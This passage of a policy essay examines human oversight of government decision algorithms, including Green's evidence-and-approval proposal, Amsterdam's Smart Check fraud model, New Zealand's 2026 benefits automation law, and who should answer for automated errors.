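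A few overrides can make a large difference when the group they affect is small. Only 20 of every 1,000 Polish jobseekers were in the first profile, so clerks who moved another 10 into it would have enlarged it by half while changing only 1 per cent of all results. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, ran a simulation on a standard research dataset and similarly found that officials had a significant effect on the overall outcome even when they could change only a limited number of recommendations. The officials in their model can also work against the aims of the people who chose the algorithm. For example, a minister might want more training places for women, while local staff give them to whoever seems most likely to find a job.

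Staff may also agree with the software because they would have reached the same conclusion without it. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested explanations written by a language model, accounted for this by asking one group of participants to predict people's incomes or reoffending without AI advice, then counting how often their answers matched the AI's wrong recommendations. If clerks working alone would have agreed with 25 per cent of a program's errors, and clerks who saw its results accepted 30 per cent, the program would have misled them in about 5 per cent of the cases it got wrong. If they accepted 95 per cent, it would have misled them in about 70 per cent.

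## Proposals that do not rest on the final human decision

The mixed results from studies of reviewers give governments little reason to assume that officials will catch a program's errors, though they don't prove that officials can't. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, wants governments to stop making that assumption. Under his proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then decide whether the agency could use it.

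### Why Green distrusts human oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. These counts depend partly on where he looked. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk tools that he included because they were controversial.

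He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, and he cites studies in which their overrides mostly made results worse. American judges, for example, have often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing. The policies that demand meaningful involvement don't define it. Some suggest explaining the algorithm to staff, which can make people trust wrong advice more.

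Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm by making a doubtful system look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. This is a strong objection, though a score could reasonably tip a close case without deciding the others.

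Green says the vast majority of research shows that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. That seems too strong for public offices, where there are few studies and where Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many faulty scores. But his proposal needs only the weaker claim that an office should find out whether its staff catch errors before it relies on them.

### Evidence first, then public approval

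In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust depends on open code and data, and on tests of accuracy and fairness that are stricter where mistakes do more damage.

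| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with software only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly people, with software only where research shows a benefit |

Robodebt would have failed this test because its averaging was unreliable, even though calculating a benefit from known earnings takes little discretion. A properly tested program for Spain's electricity subsidy could run mostly by itself. Deciding asylum claims takes a lot of judgement, so the Home Office would have to show that officials decide better with its summaries than without them.

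When people and software will work together, Green wants experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency would monitor the system, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an accountable body approves it. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency must publish a proposed regulation, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Courts can review the result.

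### Amsterdam's trial of a fraud model

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check before deciding whether to adopt it. The model selected welfare applications for investigation, and the city hoped it would find more faulty applications while investigating fewer people. The developers trained it on past investigations, using 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and leaving out nationality, gender and age. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025.

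Leaving these out did not prevent bias. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applications for investigation than the existing process did, and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved it. The city ended the project late that year.

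The correction may have fit the data from past investigations better than it fit the new applicants, and some of the shift may have been chance. Either way, tests on past data made the model look fairer than it was in use. Once the model was stopped, caseworkers chose which cases to investigate, and their choices deserve the same scrutiny.

An advisory body that included people on benefits had opposed the project, but it had no power to stop the trial. Green's second stage would have required someone outside the department to approve the model before the city adopted it.

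### Cost, political will and systems already in use

Smart Check cost Amsterdam roughly €500,000, which is far less than Robodebt cost but a lot for a small council. Testing the staff as well as the software costs more. If a tool cut the share of decisions that staff get wrong from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, an office would need about 430 cases with the tool and 430 without it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Experts would have to establish the right answer in all 860. Green would limit his procedure to high-stakes uses. Agencies with similar tools could also share some of the work, though each would still need to check how its own staff used them.

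Political will is harder to secure. Green says that public participation remains an open challenge, and that American campaigners had to overcome strong agency resistance to win bans on facial recognition. Approval is also less meaningful when it rests on incomplete information. An Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt after reading a proposal that did not mention averaging. And voters may want a harsh system. ICE carried out an elected president's order by stopping its detention tool from recommending release. Democratic approval could then make an unjust system look legitimate, which is Green's complaint about human oversight.

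His two stages take place before an agency adopts a tool, so they would not cover tools already in use. A legislature could set a date by which each existing system must be approved or shut down, starting with those that can cut off someone's income or lead to detention. It would also have to decide which changes require a new review. Holding a public vote every time an agency retrained a model would be unworkable, but a large change in who gets flagged could trigger one.

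### Human oversight across a system's life

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, would strengthen human oversight rather than replace it. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people fighting technology-driven benefit cuts. Like Green, they would first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate. If it is, they want people involved from early planning and purchase until the agency retires the system. They also want current benefit recipients to have a say, staff to have the time and training to overturn decisions, and somebody to have the power to change or suspend the system.

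The proposals differ mainly in what an agency may do when the evidence is missing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices or what training reviewers need. They would have agencies choose an approach and monitor it, whereas Green would not let an agency start until it had evidence.

The CDT report nevertheless states that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, and cites Green's article, although he argues nearly the opposite. The report's practical advice doesn't depend on that citation. More time and the power to suspend a faulty program would help in offices that already use the software, where Green's proposal helps least.

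### The case for less human judgement

In *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, Frankel (2025) argues that critics compare software with an idealised official. Human immigration decisions in the United States can be biased, and they change with the government. In 2014 an appeals board held that some victims of domestic violence could qualify for asylum. Attorneys general reversed that position in 2018, restored it in 2021 and reversed it again in 2025. That year the Trump administration dismissed nearly 100 of about 700 immigration judges, focusing on those who granted asylum more often than average.

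Judges also differ from one another under the same government. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2009 study that Frankel cites, found that judges in the same office reached very different results in similar cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Suppose each judge decides 100 claims, and the same number of applicants qualify in each set. Whatever that number is, the two judges must make at least 83 mistakes between them. If 40 qualify, for example, one wrongly refuses at least 35 people and the other wrongly accepts at least 48.

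A program would decide identical applications the same way, but its decisions could still be wrong. If it were trained on both judges' past decisions, it might grant about half the claims but choose the wrong ones. An asylum seeker's outcome would no longer depend on which judge she drew, but if the program was wrong about claims like hers, it would refuse every one of them.

Frankel hopes software could shield individual decisions from politics. He would have an independent committee review the software, and require notice and comment before officials could change it. He also thinks it could speed up simple cases, and suggests starting with U visas, which are for crime victims who help the police. Applicants must supply a certificate from a law enforcement official, so software could quickly check whether a claim looks genuine. Applicants now wait two and a half years or more for that first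 check, and passing it can bring a work permit and protection from deportation. But Congress caps these visas at 10,000 a year, so faster checks would not shorten the queue for the visa itself.

Frankel's use of ICE's detention tool as evidence is less convincing. He suggests that the algorithm may have been "doing just fine on its own" until officials interfered. But early on, supervisors released far more people than the program recommended. The episode does support his proposal for notice and comment, which would have forced ICE to announce and defend each change to the program's rules.

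South Africa's Home Affairs department wants to reduce human discretion to fight corruption. Leon Schreiber, the minister, says automation is replacing corruption. ITWeb reports that the department plans to have machine learning make yes-or-no decisions on visas, with people stepping in only when the system detects an anomaly. The department's online system already handles short visits from 53 countries and issues approvals within 24 hours instead of weeks. The department plans to add study and work visas in early 2027.

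An applicant can't bribe an official who never sees her file, but she could still bribe someone who edits the databases or handles anomalies. Home Affairs would therefore need to record who changed what. Honest applicants also need a way to correct mistakes, as South Africans did when checks of their bank accounts wrongly disqualified them from the emergency grant. According to Green's survey, South African law prohibits solely automated decisions by default, so the department may have to rely on an exception.

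### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt inquiry recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would say in plain language that they use automation, and independent experts could examine the agencies' rules and algorithms. The inquiry also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but none appears to be in force, and the MP's bill of September 2026 had not passed as of the last report.

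Carney tests the reforms made or planned since the scandal against an imagined flawed program. He asks how people would discover the automation, how they could have a decision reviewed, whether one person's successful review would lead to wider action, and whether the government would then fix the fault. He finds that people again have adequate ways to correct their own cases, but that the reforms do too little about harm to whole groups. He also does not expect preventive checks to be enough. The American system of open hearings on new rules, which Green takes as a model, has also struggled with automated welfare. Carney wants new regulators and active oversight of programs while they run.

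### New Zealand's wider power to automate

New Zealand, by contrast, has given its benefits agency, the Ministry of Social Development, a general power to automate. The ministry had held a limited power since July 2023 and wanted clear authority to reduce its legal risk, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025). Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026, and it became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026)). *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, from the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, gives 1 July as the date the law took effect.

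In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister said the ministry would automate straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The law is broader and lets the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports. The ministry told reporters it would not use generative AI.

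The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) describes what the software will do in yearly benefit reviews and when a claimant's child grows up.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The claimant confirms the ministry's information | Software continues the benefit at the same rate |
| The claimant reports a change | A member of staff reviews the claim |
| The claimant does not reply in time | Software suspends the benefit |
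| A child turns 18 and the parent has not shown that the child still qualifies | Software removes the child from the benefit |

The ministry must normally give people 20 working days' notice, and they can reply online, by telephone or by post. If a claimant reports no changes in income or in housing and disability costs for three years, staff must consider whether they need more information. These rules are better than Robodebt's because the software does not invent an income for people who do not reply. But it still stops their payments, even though they may not have replied because a letter went astray or they were in hospital.

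The law also requires the ministry to follow a published standard on automation and to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commissioner about that standard. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, the standard requires substantial human involvement. Green would object that this sends the most doubtful systems to human reviewers without evidence that they can correct the bias. He would want the ministry to improve such a system or abandon it.

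The Privacy Commissioner's office supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. The ministry did not consult Māori specifically about the proposals, although they are overrepresented among benefit claimants. Crimp reports in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that Parliament debated the bill under urgency, which skipped the select committee stage and its public consultation. The public therefore had no formal chance to examine the power before it became law, which is the opposite of Green's second stage.

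The Green Party (2026) warned of another Robodebt and said that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs. In August the Public Service Association, a union, cited payments that were wrongly suspended after an earlier law had swamped the ministry with paperwork (*Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts*, 2026). The union attributes those mistakes to overloaded staff, so they support its warning that a ministry losing staff will struggle to monitor more automated decisions, but they are not evidence that automation failed.

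### Automating approvals only

New Zealand could keep the automatic renewals but have staff contact people who don't reply before stopping their payments. Canada already follows a similar rule for visitor visas, where only an officer can refuse an application. This approach gives a quick answer to people who plainly qualify and has staff handle the cases of those who could lose payments or be refused a visa.

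When software approves some claims, how much attention staff can give the rest depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. Suppose an office has 5,000 staff hours for 10,000 claims, or 30 minutes each. If software approves 6,000 claims, the same staff can spend 75 minutes on each of the other 4,000. If the office also cuts staff hours by 60 per cent, each remaining claim still gets 30 minutes, but from an official who knows that the software did not approve it.

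An automatic approval can also harm someone. A renewal at the same rate may pay a claimant too little, or too much, and an overpayment can become a debt she must repay years later. An office should therefore check a random sample of approvals as well as refusals. It would also be fair not to reclaim an overpayment caused by the software's mistake if the claimant gave accurate information. Approval-only automation suits renewals and simple entitlements best. It would not help choose which claims to investigate, because fraud models are designed to flag people as suspicious.

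### Who should answer for errors

Requiring a person to check software can shift the blame to that person when the software fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed sloppy detective work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers bore more responsibility because they had chosen to use the system. He would not excuse staff altogether, but would judge them by the errors they could reasonably be expected to catch.

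The agency should be the first to compensate the person harmed, since she can't know whether the data, the program or the official was at fault. A fixed payment for each wrongful suspension would also give the agency a reason to check earlier. At £100 each, HMRC would have owed about £1.44 million to the 14,400 entitled parents whose Child Benefit it suspended. Checking employment records first would have spared more than 5,000 of them and cut the bill by over £500,000.

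Suppliers should reimburse the agency for faults in their own work, and contracts can require this. In Michigan, the two contractors that settled paid less than 1 per cent of what a single class action cost the state. But a supplier that correctly programs an unlawful rule has done what the agency ordered, so the agency should remain responsible for the rule. Taxpayers fund whatever the agency pays, so compensation alone may not worry the people who approved the system. Publishing the name of the senior official who signed the justification, with yearly figures for errors and compensation, would make it harder to blame a caseworker.
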